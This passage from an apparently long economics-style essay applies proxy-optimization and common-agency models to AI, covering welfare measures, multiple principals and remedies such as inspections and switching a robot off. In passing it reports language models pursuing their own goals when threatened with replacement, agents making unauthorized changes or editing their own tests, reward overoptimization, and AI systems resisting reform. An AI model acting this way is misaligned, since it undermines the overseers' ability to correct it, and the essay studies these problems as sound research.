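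Economic growth is one possible explanation. The theorem assumes a fixed feasible set, but over the past two centuries people have become able to produce far more of almost everything. An attribute can still increase while getting a smaller share of resources if the total grows enough.

### Idle capacity and new capacity

Some critics say the theorem rules out efficiency gains, because raising any attribute in its model uses up capacity. If so, the model could not describe two countries that make peace or a factory that stops wasting fuel.

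The model allows both. The constraint K(s) ≤ 0 lets the world start in a state where K(s) is below zero, with some capacity idle. If the 100-hour example starts at (20, 50), 30 hours are wasted. The agent can then raise x to 50 without taking any time from y, and true utility rises from 11.5 to 14.1. After that, x can grow only at the expense of y. Two countries at war are in a similar position, since peace would let them enjoy what they already know how to produce.

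Even with such gains, the agent still ends up at (100, 0), with a true utility of 10. In a very wasteful world, that may be an improvement. A principal who starts at (5, 5), with a true utility of 4.5, ends up more than twice as well off. But when the compactness condition holds and the floor is low enough, the theorem predicts a large loss from any starting state, however wasteful.

The critics are right that the model doesn't account for inventions. Buying a better engine that managers had ignored on the market uses idle capacity, but inventing one enlarges the feasible set, so K has to change. England's industrialization began with inventions such as mechanical spinning and smelting iron with coke, so a model with a fixed K leaves out much of what made people richer.

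### How much growth makes up for an omission

Suppose the limit in the example is x + y ≤ B and the budget B grows. The argument behind Theorem 1 applies at every budget, so an agent that maximizes x still reduces y to its minimum. Any benefit to the principal has to come from x.

If true utility is √x + √y and the floor is zero, the agent's choice is worth √B, where B is the budget. A budget of 180 restores the principal's starting level of 13.4, and a budget of 200 restores the original best of 14.1. Since √B has no upper limit, enough budget growth makes up for any loss.

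She still does worse than she could. An even split of any budget B is worth √(2B), so the omission leaves her no better off than an even split of half the budget would. That loss might be worth accepting if pursuing the proxy speeds up growth, as people often say of profit. If pursuing x alone made the budget grow two percentage points a year faster than a balanced policy would, she would catch up in about 35 years.

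Growth doesn't help if she needs both attributes. When true utility is √(xy), an even split of 100 hours is worth 50, but putting the whole budget B into x, which gives (B, 0), is worth nothing however large B is. If the floor on y is slightly above zero, she can recover the lost utility, but only with a much larger budget.

| True utility | Floor of y | Budget needed to match the best use of 100 hours |
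|---|---|---|
| x + y | 0 | 100 |
| √x + √y | 0 | 200 |
| √(xy) | 1 | 2,501 |
| √(xy) | 0.01 | About 250,000 |
| √(xy) | 0 | No budget is enough |

Growth can also fail to make up for an omission when the attributes are not complements, if the value of having more of x is bounded. In the exponential example, raising s₁ from zero adds at most 1 to true utility, so no budget can offset the 147 lost when s₂ falls to a floor of −5. Whether growth can compensate for an omission therefore depends on how well more of the measured goods can replace what people have lost.

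### A smaller share of a larger budget

Most real agents leave something for the omitted attribute. If its share of the budget is α, then

y = αB

and y rises only while B grows faster than α shrinks. With the budget growing by 3 percent a year and the share falling by 2 percent a year, y grows by about 1 percent a year.

Suppose a budget divided between x and y grows from 100 to 1,000 while y's share falls from 50 to 10 percent. The amount of y doubles from 50 to 100, but an even split would have raised it to 500. The result is both a gain of 50 over the past and a shortfall of 400 from an even split. If true utility is √x + √y, it rises from 14.1 to 40, out of a possible 44.7. If it is √(xy), it rises from 50 to 300, out of a possible 500.

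The principal can be better off even if y falls. If y's share had dropped to 2 percent, y would have fallen from 50 to 20, but true utility would still have risen under either formula, to 35.8 or 140. So an overall improvement in life doesn't show that every omitted attribute has improved, or that people have lost little by omitting them.

The other half of Garfinkel's observation, that people pursue proxies harder than they used to, corresponds to a rise in Wang and Huang's λ, the influence of the evaluation on the agent. When λ is 0.5, the omitted attribute y gets 20 of the 100 hours. With a budget of 1,000 hours, y gets 200 if λ stays at 0.5, 83 if λ rises to 0.7, and only 10 if λ rises to 0.9. Once λ passes about 0.86, y gets less than its original 20 hours.

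In these terms, Garfinkel's observation suggests that growth has so far outpaced the rise in λ. AI could increase both, and the past is a weak guide to which will increase faster. The budget may also depend on the agents' choices, such as how much they invest in AI capacity. And growth cannot increase everything people value, since Christiano is partly concerned with humanity's share of influence over the future.

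### Technology that lowers the floor

New technology can also make worse states possible. People in rowing boats cannot empty a sea of fish, but a fleet with sonar and huge nets might come close. In the model, this lowers the floor for fish.

A larger feasible set can't hurt a principal whose agent pursues her complete true utility, because the agent will ignore the bad additions. It can hurt her if the agent pursues an incomplete proxy. Suppose true utility is √(xy), the proxy counts only x, the budget is 100 and the floor of y is 10. The agent chooses (90, 10), which is worth 30. If a new technology then raises the budget to 1,000 and lowers the floor to 0.1, the agent chooses (999.9, 0.1), which is worth only about 10. With the floor still at 10, the same growth would have raised true utility to about 99.

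With this utility function, a floor ten times lower cancels out a roughly tenfold increase in the budget. AI could plausibly both lower the floor and increase the budget. In the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), an independent group of experts writes that AI could make productivity grow much faster but could also lead to mass unemployment and new weapons.

### Health and leisure since the Industrial Revolution

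The proxy that best fits Garfinkel's observation is gross domestic product (GDP), which measures the value of what an economy produces. It doesn't count how long people live or how much free time they have, but both have increased. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025) puts the global average at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023. According to Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half*, workers in today's rich countries put in 2,700 to 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and 1,300 to 1,800 more recently.

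To compare such changes with changes in income, Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine someone who will live as a random member of a country's population, with its death rates, working hours and inequality. They calculate how much this person's consumption would have to change to make life in one country or year as good as life in another. In the simplest version, expected lifetime utility is

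e × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − ½σ²)

where e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure and σ² measures inequality in consumption. The constant ū helps set the value of being alive. Because the formula multiplies life expectancy by the value of each year, the two are complements in value, and more consumption is worth more to people who live longer.

In seven countries between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare on this measure grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year, while income grew by 2.1 percent. Longer lives added about 1.15 percentage points to welfare growth, while reduced leisure and greater inequality subtracted about 0.25. In the United States, average hours of work per person, counting people without jobs, rose from 810 to 889 a year between 1984 and 2006. Jones and Klenow estimate that this and rising inequality reduced Americans' welfare growth by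 0.42 percentage points a year, less than half of what they gained from living longer.

The American figures also show how an attribute can improve and still fall short of what was possible. Life expectancy in the United States rose from 75.0 to 77.4 years over this period, but by 2005 it had reached 80.1 in France, where income per person was about two-thirds as high. The French also worked far fewer hours and had less inequality. Taking all this into account, Jones and Klenow put French welfare at 92 percent of the American level. Their comparison doesn't show whether Americans could have had longer lives and more leisure without giving up some income.

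These results depend on a judgment about the value of life. The main estimates use $6 million for the remaining life of a 40-year-old American. With $5 million, the typical gap between welfare growth and income growth is 0.85 percentage points, and with $7 million it is 1.11. The measure also leaves out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom, so it is an incomplete proxy too.

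Longer lives are also a favourable test of what happens to omitted attributes, because better health often raises output and higher output often improves health. Food, housing and medical care lengthen lives, and growth has helped governments pay for hospitals and schools. Leisure competes with output more directly, since a year has only 8,760 hours however rich people become. Growth can raise output per hour, but someone still has to decide whether to use the gain for more output or more free time.

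*Optimism or pessimism?* (Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong, 2021) combines wages, life expectancy, working time and inequality into one measure of welfare for early industrial England, from 1760 to 1850. Annual working time rose from about 2,500 to 3,200 hours over the period. Between 1760 and 1800, GDP per person rose slightly, but welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year because longer hours, lower real wages and growing inequality outweighed a five-year increase in life expectancy. Welfare then grew by about 0.7 percent a year until 1850 as wages rose. Over the whole period, welfare improved by about a fifth less than GDP suggests (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022, *Industrialization, health and human welfare*).

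Measured output could thus rise for most of a working life while workers became worse off, and the later recovery would not have helped those who died before it. Working hours later fell partly because growth raised wages, which made free time easier to afford, and partly because of unions and legal limits on the working day.

### Pollution and species loss

The role of law is clearer in the case of air pollution. Emissions from American factories fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2008 while output rose substantially. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, found that this was mainly because factories made the same kinds of products with less pollution. They estimate that regulation explains most of the decline, rather than changes in productivity or trade. By their estimate, regulation acted like a tax on pollution that doubled over the period,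 which in effect added clean air to the factories' objective.

They did not do the same for carbon dioxide. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the regulatory burden on factories' carbon dioxide emissions hardly changed, and those emissions stayed about the same. Since output rose, factories must have emitted less carbon dioxide per unit produced, perhaps because fuel costs money. But carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so steady emissions still make the climate worse.

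Governments can also remove an attribute from a measure. In January 2026, ABC News (2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The monetary comparison of costs and benefits will therefore omit these benefits, although the agency's head said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits.

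Wildlife has done worse than air quality. *Counting What Counts* includes figures for Eastern Africa in the early twenty-first century, when income per person rose from $509 to $846 a year while a biodiversity index, which estimates how much of an area's original wildlife remains, fell from 73 to 68 percent. Here the omitted attribute declined in absolute terms, and later growth can't bring back a species that has died out. The figures don't show that rising incomes caused the decline, and for people this poor the extra income may well have been worth more than what they lost.

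The expert group behind these figures wants governments to publish 31 indicators alongside GDP, including measures of health, inequality and the state of nature. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect that data. Governments were still discussing the proposal in June 2026, and it is too new to have affected any of these outcomes.

The theorem concerns a proxy that never changes, but people have kept revising their proxies and passing laws to limit the damage. The historical record is therefore consistent with the theorem, though it is evidence against the idea that relying heavily on proxies soon makes life worse. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects such corrections to stop working eventually, partly because he thinks AI systems pursuing simple goals will oppose large attempts at reform. The past two centuries cannot test that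 prediction, because people ran both the factories and the agencies that regulated them.

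## One AI system serving many principals

The American factories that cut their air pollution answered to both owners, who rewarded output, and regulators, who penalized emissions. Economists call it common agency when several principals each try to influence the same agent. AI systems are normally in this position. A chatbot on an airline's website, for example, answers to its developer, the airline and the passenger, and can also affect people who never use it.

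### Principals who do not coordinate

Bernheim and Whinston (1986) built the general model of one agent with several principals in *Common Agency*. Sometimes several parties choose to hire the same agent. In 1972, for example, agents and brokers, who often sold for several manufacturers, handled more than $85 billion of the $695 billion in recorded American wholesale trade. In other cases the decision already belongs to the agent and others try to influence it, as when state and federal governments tax the same firm or a brand manager reports to both the marketing and finance departments.

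In the model, each of J principals announces what she will pay for every possible outcome. The agent then chooses an action that the principals cannot observe and that determines how likely each outcome is. He cares only about the total pay on offer. A principal can therefore plan her offer by first cancelling whatever the others have promised and then setting the total she prefers. In equilibrium, no principal wants to change the total.

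The principals therefore never overpay for the action they get, because any of them would gain by switching to a cheaper way of inducing it. But they may get the wrong action, because in equilibrium each principal weighs only 1/J of the group's gain from extra effort against the full cost of paying for it. Bernheim and Whinston show that when the agent decides only how hard to work, he usually works less than the principals would want if they acted together.

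Separate principals can do as well as a united group if the agent doesn't mind risk, if he has no preference among the actions, or if his favourite action is the one they would jointly choose. In each of these cases, a united group would lose nothing by being unable to observe him. Otherwise, as long as the agent's choice responds smoothly to pay, the separate principals do worse.

### Why separate bonuses add up to less

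Avinash Dixit combined common agency with the multitask model in a 1996 book on economic policy making. The lecture notes *Incentives for Effort* (2009) derive the result for two principals and extend it to any number.

Suppose there are n tasks and n principals. Each principal values a unit of her own task at 1 and the other tasks at nothing, but all of them can see every result. Effort t on a task costs the agent ½ct², the measured result has variance σ², and the agent's risk aversion is r. If the principals' bonuses for a task total b per unit, he chooses t = b/c. Let k = rσ²c. Principals acting together would set b = 1/(1 + k), as in Holmström's formula for a single task.

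Now let principal i choose her own part of the bonus, bᵢ, while the others' parts add up to h, so that b = bᵢ + h. She can lower the agent's salary until he only just accepts, so she wants the largest joint gain for the two of them:

(vᵢ + h)b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rσ²b²

Here vᵢ is 1 if the task is hers and 0 if it is not. The first term contains her benefit and the money the agent collects from the others, and the remaining terms are his effort and his risk. Setting the derivative to zero gives vᵢ + h = (1 + k)b, and since h = b − bᵢ,

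bᵢ = vᵢ − kb

Adding this up over all n principals gives b = 1 − nkb, or

b = 1 / (1 + nk)

The table shows the case k = 0.5. The last column compares the surplus, after effort and risk, with what the same principals would get if they acted together.

| Principals | Bonus from the task's own principal | Bonus from each other principal | Total bonus | Share of joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
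| 1 | 0.67 | none | 0.67 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 0.29 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 44% |

Each principal pays the agent more for her own task than a united group would, and penalizes him for good results on the other principals' tasks. She has a reason to do this even if she bears the others no ill will. Another principal's bonus makes the agent's income risky, and a small penalty on the same result removes some of that risk. The penalty also reduces his effort, but he and the principal who imposed it lose almost nothing from a small reduction, because his last unit of effort was barely worth making. He will therefore accept a lower salary, and that principal keeps the saving, while the lost effort harms a different principal.

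In *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations*, Dixit (1997) compares private firms with public bodies. A government agency may answer to legislators, courts, the press and the public, and Dixit's model offers a reason why its staff have weak incentives even when all of these principals want better results.

### When each principal sees only her own results

The dilution depends on the principals being able to reward or penalize one another's results. If each can see only her own results, h is zero and the bonus returns to 1/(1 + k), however many principals there are. *Incentives for Effort* notes that this separation is hard to maintain in politics, where information and influence spread easily.

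That calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If they compete for the agent's effort, principals who see only their own results push too hard, because none of them counts the work she draws away from the others. For two tasks with a cross-term θ, measured as a fraction of c, the bonuses are

Acting together: 1 / [1 + (1 + θ)k]

Each seeing only her own result: 1 / [1 + (1 − θ²)k]

With k = 0.5 and θ = 0.5, the separate principals pay a bonus rate of 0.73, when 0.57 would be best for the pair. If θ is −0.5, so that each task makes the other easier, they still pay 0.73, but the best rate is 0.80. They now pay too little because neither counts the help her bonus gives the other.

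Carrasco (2010), in *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem*, also finds stronger incentives with two principals. A firm carries out two public projects and privately learns how cheaply it can do so. The model assumes that effort on one project competes with effort on the other. A single regulator weakens the firm's incentives to cut costs, because strong ones would let an efficient firm keep large profits. When each project has its own regulator, who contracts only on that project, the regulators compete for the firm's attention. Costs are then lower, and the firm keeps more of the gains and invests more in its abilities beforehand.

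However, sharing information can help a principal. Costa Lima, Moreira and colleagues (2026), in *Information alliance in common agency*, study two projects with no physical connection and find that a principal gains by telling the other how her own project turned out. Several principals who can see everything also don't have to weaken incentives. *Incentives in Common Agency* proposes a form of monitoring that can lead the agent to see his tasks as complementary ways to earn money, if his aversion to risk falls fast enough as he gets richer. Each principal's bonus then also encourages work for the others. The 1/(1 + nk) formula therefore applies to one kind of contract, and a different arrangement can reverse the result.

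### What happens to omitted attributes

A second principal can protect an attribute that the first one leaves out. Suppose a firm rewards output and cannot measure safety. With k at 0.5, it offers a bonus of 0.67 for output and nothing for safety. Then a regulator arrives who cares only about safety and can measure both. The total bonus for safety rises from zero to 0.67, while the bonus for output falls to 0.50 because the regulator penalizes it slightly. If the firm later learned to measure safety, it would penalize safety too, and the safety bonus would also fall to 0.50, so better measurement by the firm would leave safety less protected.

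Competition between principals can also offset their biases. According to Carrasco, *Biased managers, organizational design, and incentive provision* (Costa, Ferreira and Moreira, 2005) starts from a model like Dixit's but lets each principal favour some activities over others. In that model, two principals can do better than one when the biases are large enough. A single principal with a badly incomplete objective may therefore be worse than two who compete.

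Adding principals does not directly help an attribute that none of them measures, but it may help indirectly by weakening the bonuses. In the earlier example, the agent gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of an unmeasured task, which competes with the measured task through a cross-term of 0.5. Suppose a unit of the measured task is worth 2 to the principals as a group, and the risk is such that n separate principals offer a total bonus of 2/(1 + 0.5n).

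| Principals | Total bonus | Measured work | Unmeasured work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Going from one principal to five more than doubles the unmeasured work and nearly eliminates the measured work. After accounting for effort and risk, the five principals do better than one who ignores the unmeasured work if each unit of that work is worth more than about 1.14 to them. A single principal who knew the value of the unmeasured work could do at least as well by choosing the lower bonus. The weak incentives help only because the single principal would otherwise ignore the unmeasured work, and only because this agent likes doing it.

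An attribute can also go unmeasured because there are many principals. Suppose 50 businesses use the same AI system, and a $100,000 audit would prevent errors that cost them $1 million in total. If the losses are equal, the audit would save each business $20,000, so none will pay for it alone, although they all want the same thing.

### How AI developers rank principals

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that anyone who calls an AI system aligned must say for whom. LaCroix describes misalignment along three axes: whether the objective matches the principal's goal, what the principal can observe, and whose interests count. The third axis covers developers and companies as well as the people a system affects. A system could have an accurate objective and work transparently, yet serve one group at another's expense.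 In predictive policing, for instance, the communities most affected by a model's errors are the least able to get them corrected.

Common agency models leave out people who offer the agent no reward, unless someone else rewards it on their behalf. A resident whose street gets extra patrols because of biased arrest data has made no offer, so her losses do not enter the agent's total. LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a governance problem, in which institutions decide how much misalignment is acceptable and for whom. The paper classifies conflicts but does not predict who will win them.

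AI developers have published rules for some of these conflicts. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of principals: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict. An operator may restrict what Claude discusses, for example, but may not turn it against users. Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere, and should give basic safety information when a life is at risk. Claude does not follow instructions from third parties, who are not principals, but it should still consider their interests.

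The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, the instructions of the business or programmer using the model, and those of the user. Default guidelines come last, and any of those instructions can change them. Text that the model finds on a web page or receives from a tool has no authority by default, even if it contains commands.

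Unlike the economic models, these rankings can let a trivial wish of the business override a strong wish of the user, unless a rule protects the user. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, a principal with more at stake offers more, and the agent compares the totals. The protective rules act as floors on attributes such as honesty or physical safety, and a business cannot push the model below them. As in the omission theorem, the result for the user depends heavily on how high the floors are and whether they cover the attributes that matter.

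### Advertisers and users

The difference shows up when a travel assistant that earns money from advertising chooses which of two hotels to recommend. Suppose hotel A is worth 10 to the traveller but gains nothing from one more guest because it is full most nights. Hotel B is worth 7 to the traveller and would earn 2 from the booking. The total value is 10 if the assistant recommends A and 9 if it recommends B.

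If both parties could reward the assistant for its choice, the traveller would offer up to 3 for hotel A, and hotel B would offer up to 2 for itself. The assistant would recommend A, the better choice overall. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) shows more generally that competing principals can reach an efficient outcome when everyone has complete information, and applies the theory to interest groups that try to influence government policy.

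A traveller rarely has complete information, so she may give the assistant a good rating after a pleasant stay at hotel B without learning that she would have preferred A. If only hotel B can reward the recommendation itself, its offer of 2 leads the assistant to recommend B, and the total value falls by 1. The omitted attribute is the quality of hotel A, which she never saw.

The efficient recommendation can also leave the traveller worse off. If hotel B would earn 4 instead of 2, recommending it produces a total value of 11, and the hotel can outbid her even when both have complete information. She loses 3, and nothing in the model requires anyone to compensate her. A rule that the assistant must give each user its honest opinion would protect her in both cases, but it would reduce total value by 1 when the hotel would earn 4.

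### The developer goes first

Dixit's formula applies to an AI system only if something corresponds to k. A principal penalizes other principals' tasks because a safer income lets her pay the agent a lower salary. A language model has no salary, and a business pays the same price for its answers whether or not the model's rewards are risky. For an agent that simply follows its instructions or rewards, k is zero and the formula predicts no dilution. Conflicting instructions can still produce poor work, but for a different reason. Someone who writes a prompt can also mark every request as urgent at no cost, whereas a principal in the economic models has to pay for emphasis.

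The order of events also differs. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the principals make their offers at the same time, and each can cancel what the others have offered. The developer of an AI system chooses its training before any business or user arrives, and businesses and users can't undo that training with a prompt. In Wang and Huang's terms, these later principals compete only over the behaviour that the system's absorbed goals don't determine.

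The developer of an AI system that serves many principals can protect attributes that no later principal will reward, such as the interests of third parties. But the developer's omissions also spread to every customer. If fifty firms hire fifty accountants, a few of them may object to a practice that the others overlook, but fifty copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things. The concern is greater if one controller directs the AI systems of many firms.

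Bernheim and Whinston describe an intermediary that somewhat resembles an AI developer. The principals make their offers to a risk-neutral intermediary, who alone deals with the agent. The principals then get the result they would have reached by cooperating, but only if they cannot deal with the agent directly. An AI developer similarly collects money from businesses and subscribers and decides how the model behaves. But its customers also instruct the model directly. In addition, a developer that seeks only to maximize what its customers pay has no reason to consider the interests of people who pay nothing.

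LaCroix, like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, traces conflicts with AI systems to objectives that people cannot specify completely. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, put more weight on goals that nobody chose. They cite tests in which language models pursued goals of their own, sometimes when the test involved a threat to replace them. If such goals survive training, the agent has preferences among its actions, which violates one of Bernheim and Whinston's conditions for an efficient result.

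### AI systems that delegate to other AI systems

Rauba and colleagues study systems where one AI agent supervises others, dividing a job among them and combining their answers. The supervisor is then an agent of a human and a principal to the agents it supervises. It cannot see all the information they have, because each works from its own limited context, may report only part of its reasoning and has parameters that nobody can easily interpret. Rauba and colleagues call the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does "agency loss".

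They argue that hidden information does no harm by itself if the assistants report truthfully and share the supervisor's goals. LaCroix disagrees, arguing that an agent with exactly the right objective can still do the wrong thing because it lacks information. Suppose a user tells a supervising agent that she is allergic to nuts and asks it to plan a dinner. If the supervisor then asks an assistant for a well-reviewed restaurant without mentioning the allergy, its request omits an attribute that the user stated clearly. The assistant may choose a place where she can't eat safely, even if its only objective is what is best for her.

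## Remedies that the models support

The supervising agent could have prevented the bad dinner by passing on the nut allergy, but people can pass on only what they think to mention. The formal models also support remedies for attributes that nobody can measure or nobody has listed. Each remedy works only under certain conditions, and each assumes that people know something other than the missing attributes.

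### Weaker rewards and fewer distractions

An employer can't pay for work she can't measure, but Holmström and Milgrom point out that she can encourage it by lowering the bonus for competing work or by forbidding that work. To choose the right bonus, she has to know what work it leaves out, how much that work is worth, and how much of it the measured work displaces.

Scaling down the reward has no effect on a system that maximizes only that reward, but developers of language models usually subtract a penalty from it, equal to β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty follows the rule from the railway example, with pressure k equal to 1/β, so halving the reward halves the pressure. If the initial probability of a crash is 1 in 1,000, reducing the pressure from 50 to 20 raises the average value to people from 0.62 to 0.88. The penalty works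 only if the starting model already behaves acceptably.

Holmström and Milgrom study bans by modeling an employee who can do private business during working hours. They assume that an employer can ban personal phone calls more easily than she can limit them to 2 percent of the day. Suppose an hour of his work is worth $10 to the firm, and t hours a week of private business are worth 20√t dollars to him. He does private business until another hour of it is worth less to him than the commission he would earn by working that hour.

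With a commission of $8 an hour, the employee spends about 1.6 hours a week on private business. That is worth $25 to him and costs the firm about $16 of work, so the firm should allow it and pay him a lower salary. With a commission of $2, he spends 25 hours on it, which is worth $100 to him and costs the firm $250, so the firm should ban it. The harder his work is to measure, the lower the best commission and the more the firm should forbid (Propositions 3 and 4). Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this explains why bureaucracies have rigid rules.

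A developer can impose the equivalent of a ban on an AI agent by withholding tools and permissions, such as the ability to edit the tests that score its code. The employer in the model knows every activity the employee might take up. A developer who doesn't know everything the agent might do can forbid all but a few approved actions, and then she needs to know only what the job requires. But access rules can't stop an agent that is allowed to write code from writing it carelessly.

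### Separate jobs for measured and unmeasured work

If a bonus would make an agent neglect the unmeasured work, the principal can give that work to someone else. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a principal divides many small tasks between two equally able agents. She should make only one agent responsible for each task, because paying both for the same result exposes both to its risk (Proposition 5). One agent should take the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should take the rest, with weaker rewards and less work (Propositions 6 and 7).

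Suppose the home renovation is big enough for two contractors, each with the same costs as before and still willing to work 40 hours without a bonus. If both do both kinds of work, any bonus for timeliness makes them abandon care, so the homeowner pays fixed wages and the surplus is $4,000. If one contractor handles only care, for a fixed wage, the homeowner can offer the other about $41 for each hour spent on timeliness. The second contractor then works 60 hours, and the surplus rises to about $4,500.

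A developer could similarly reward one model for code that passes tests and use a second model that was never trained on that reward to review the code for other qualities. Two copies of the same model with different instructions would not be enough, since both would have the same tendencies. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that an AI auditor with the same priors as the agent it checks will have the same blind spots.

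Holmström and Milgrom's general result comes from saving on risk premiums, which don't arise in a model without risk aversion. The contractors' example doesn't depend on risk, so its logic carries over better to such a model. In both cases, the principal must know the tasks and how well she can measure each one. She must also be able to separate them, and Holmström and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how easily she can. A worker may always be able to trade care for speed within a single task.

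### Holding omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for remedies in the same settings where their theorem predicts unlimited losses. They also assume that utility is concave and the constraint is convex, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute is no more valuable and no easier to supply than the last.

A simple remedy is to require the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level. The human gives the robot a proxy equal to her true utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels. The proxy and true utility are then equal in every state the robot can reach, so any increase in the proxy also increases true utility (Proposition 2).

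This rules out harm but can also rule out progress. If the 100-hour example starts at (20, 80), the robot can do nothing, because every extra hour for x would have to come from y. If it starts at (20, 50), the robot can still put the 30 idle hours into x.

The human doesn't have to value the omitted attributes correctly, but the robot has to recognize them without a list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this difficult. Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by discouraging changes to the world in general. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one such method, which penalizes a system for making states of the world unreachable. Such a penalty can also discourage changes that people want.

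*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests how well language models avoid unauthorized changes while doing a task. Its researchers gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specified which changes each request authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

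Many failures came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when there were two with the same subject. The models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of these cases, despite instructions to ask. On clear requests, 4.1 percent of the runs that achieved the goal still included an unauthorized change. The rate across all tasks ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and newer models may do better. The test counts unauthorized changes even if they do no harm. It also requires a written boundary for each task, which users rarely provide.

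### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other approach lets the human inspect the world at regular intervals. Each time, she can keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off.

If the human knows only that the robot will raise the proxy, the best result she can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching it off at once (Proposition 3). The robot might raise x by 0.01 a minute, which counts as progress on the proxy, while destroying 100 units of y a minute. However short the interval between inspections, a robot could be wasteful enough to do harm before she can react.

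The model therefore assumes that the robot is efficient. This means it never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy and puts no attribute further from its starting level and at least one closer. The robot can still take hours from y, but only to spend them on x.

By Theorem 3, if the human's proxy can include J attributes, she should choose the J with the highest sensitivity, meaning those where one more unit of capacity would add most to her true utility. At (20, 80), she should reward x. With this choice, any efficient move that raises the proxy leaves her better off, provided the move is short enough.

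An efficient robot moves capacity from attributes the human currently values less to those she values more. Her gain grows in proportion to the distance moved. The error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of that distance, so the gain exceeds the error over short distances.

Proposition 4 turns this into a condition on speed. If the robot's speed is below ε and the human inspects the world every δ units of time, the world moves less than εδ between inspections. She is sure to gain if

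speed × time between inspections ≤ distance over which the proxy is safe

A robot that works ten times as fast therefore needs inspections ten times as often. The safe distance also shrinks as the human approaches the best state. From (20, 80), she stays better off than at her last inspection until the robot has moved 60 hours to x. From (40, 60), the limit is 20 hours, and from (49, 51) it is 2.

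If she inspects weekly and the robot moves 10 hours a week out of y, she can stop it at (50, 50). If it moves 70 hours a week, the first week takes the world to (90, 10) and lowers true utility from 13.4 to 12.6. Rewarding y for the next week would only return the world to (20, 80), where it started.

This remedy requires the human to know a lot. The model limits how many attributes the proxy can hold at once, but it lets her choose any of them. If she can't measure y at all, she can't reward it later, and all she can do is switch the robot off at (50, 50). To know when to do that, she has to notice that y has become scarce even though x keeps rising steadily. She might learn this from complaints or from experts, like the testers who felt that OpenAI's flattering model was slightly off. The robot must also let her change its proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note.

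*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated updates on a small language model. A large reward model supplied the judgments in place of people, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected new judgments of the language model's latest answers, retrained the proxy and optimized against it again. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round, and keeping the judgments from every round helped a lot. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

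Restarting each round from the original model was safer, because models that continued from their previous state often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Outside training, people may not be able to restart, because an agent's earlier actions have already changed the world. The experiment also can't show what happens when people fail to notice a decline, because it used the large reward model to define what counted as good.

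*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes alignment as ongoing maintenance and predicts that the main constraint will be people's limited capacity to check AI work. If agents get faster and inspectors do not, the speed condition will eventually fail. Paying for more checks may not solve this. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds that extra verification need not raise welfare, although shifting money to it from AI capacity can.

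### Combining the two methods

Updating the proxy guarantees improvement only until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, where J is the number of attributes the proxy can include. This can happen far from the best state. Suppose four attributes share 120 hours, true utility is the sum of their square roots, and the proxy can include only two attributes. At (10, 10, 10, 90), the first three are equally sensitive. If the human rewards two of them, the robot might take hours from the third instead of the fourth, which would lower true utility.

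The reward in Proposition 5 avoids this by including both the most and least sensitive attributes, while the robot holds all the others fixed. The robot can then only move hours between those two, and does so until they are equally sensitive.

| Inspection | Hours for each attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 10, 10, 90 | 18.97 |
| 1 | 50, 10, 10, 50 | 20.47 |
| 2 | 30, 30, 10, 50 | 21.19 |
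| 3 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 21.91 |

True utility rises every time and can't rise forever, so it approaches a limit. If two attributes still differed in sensitivity at that limit, moving capacity between them would raise true utility further. So at the limit, all the attributes must be equally sensitive and no capacity can be idle. The concavity and convexity assumptions then ensure that no feasible state is better.

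The human now has to identify both the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot still has to hold fixed everything she hasn't mentioned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both would be hard to implement.

### Choosing at random among good actions

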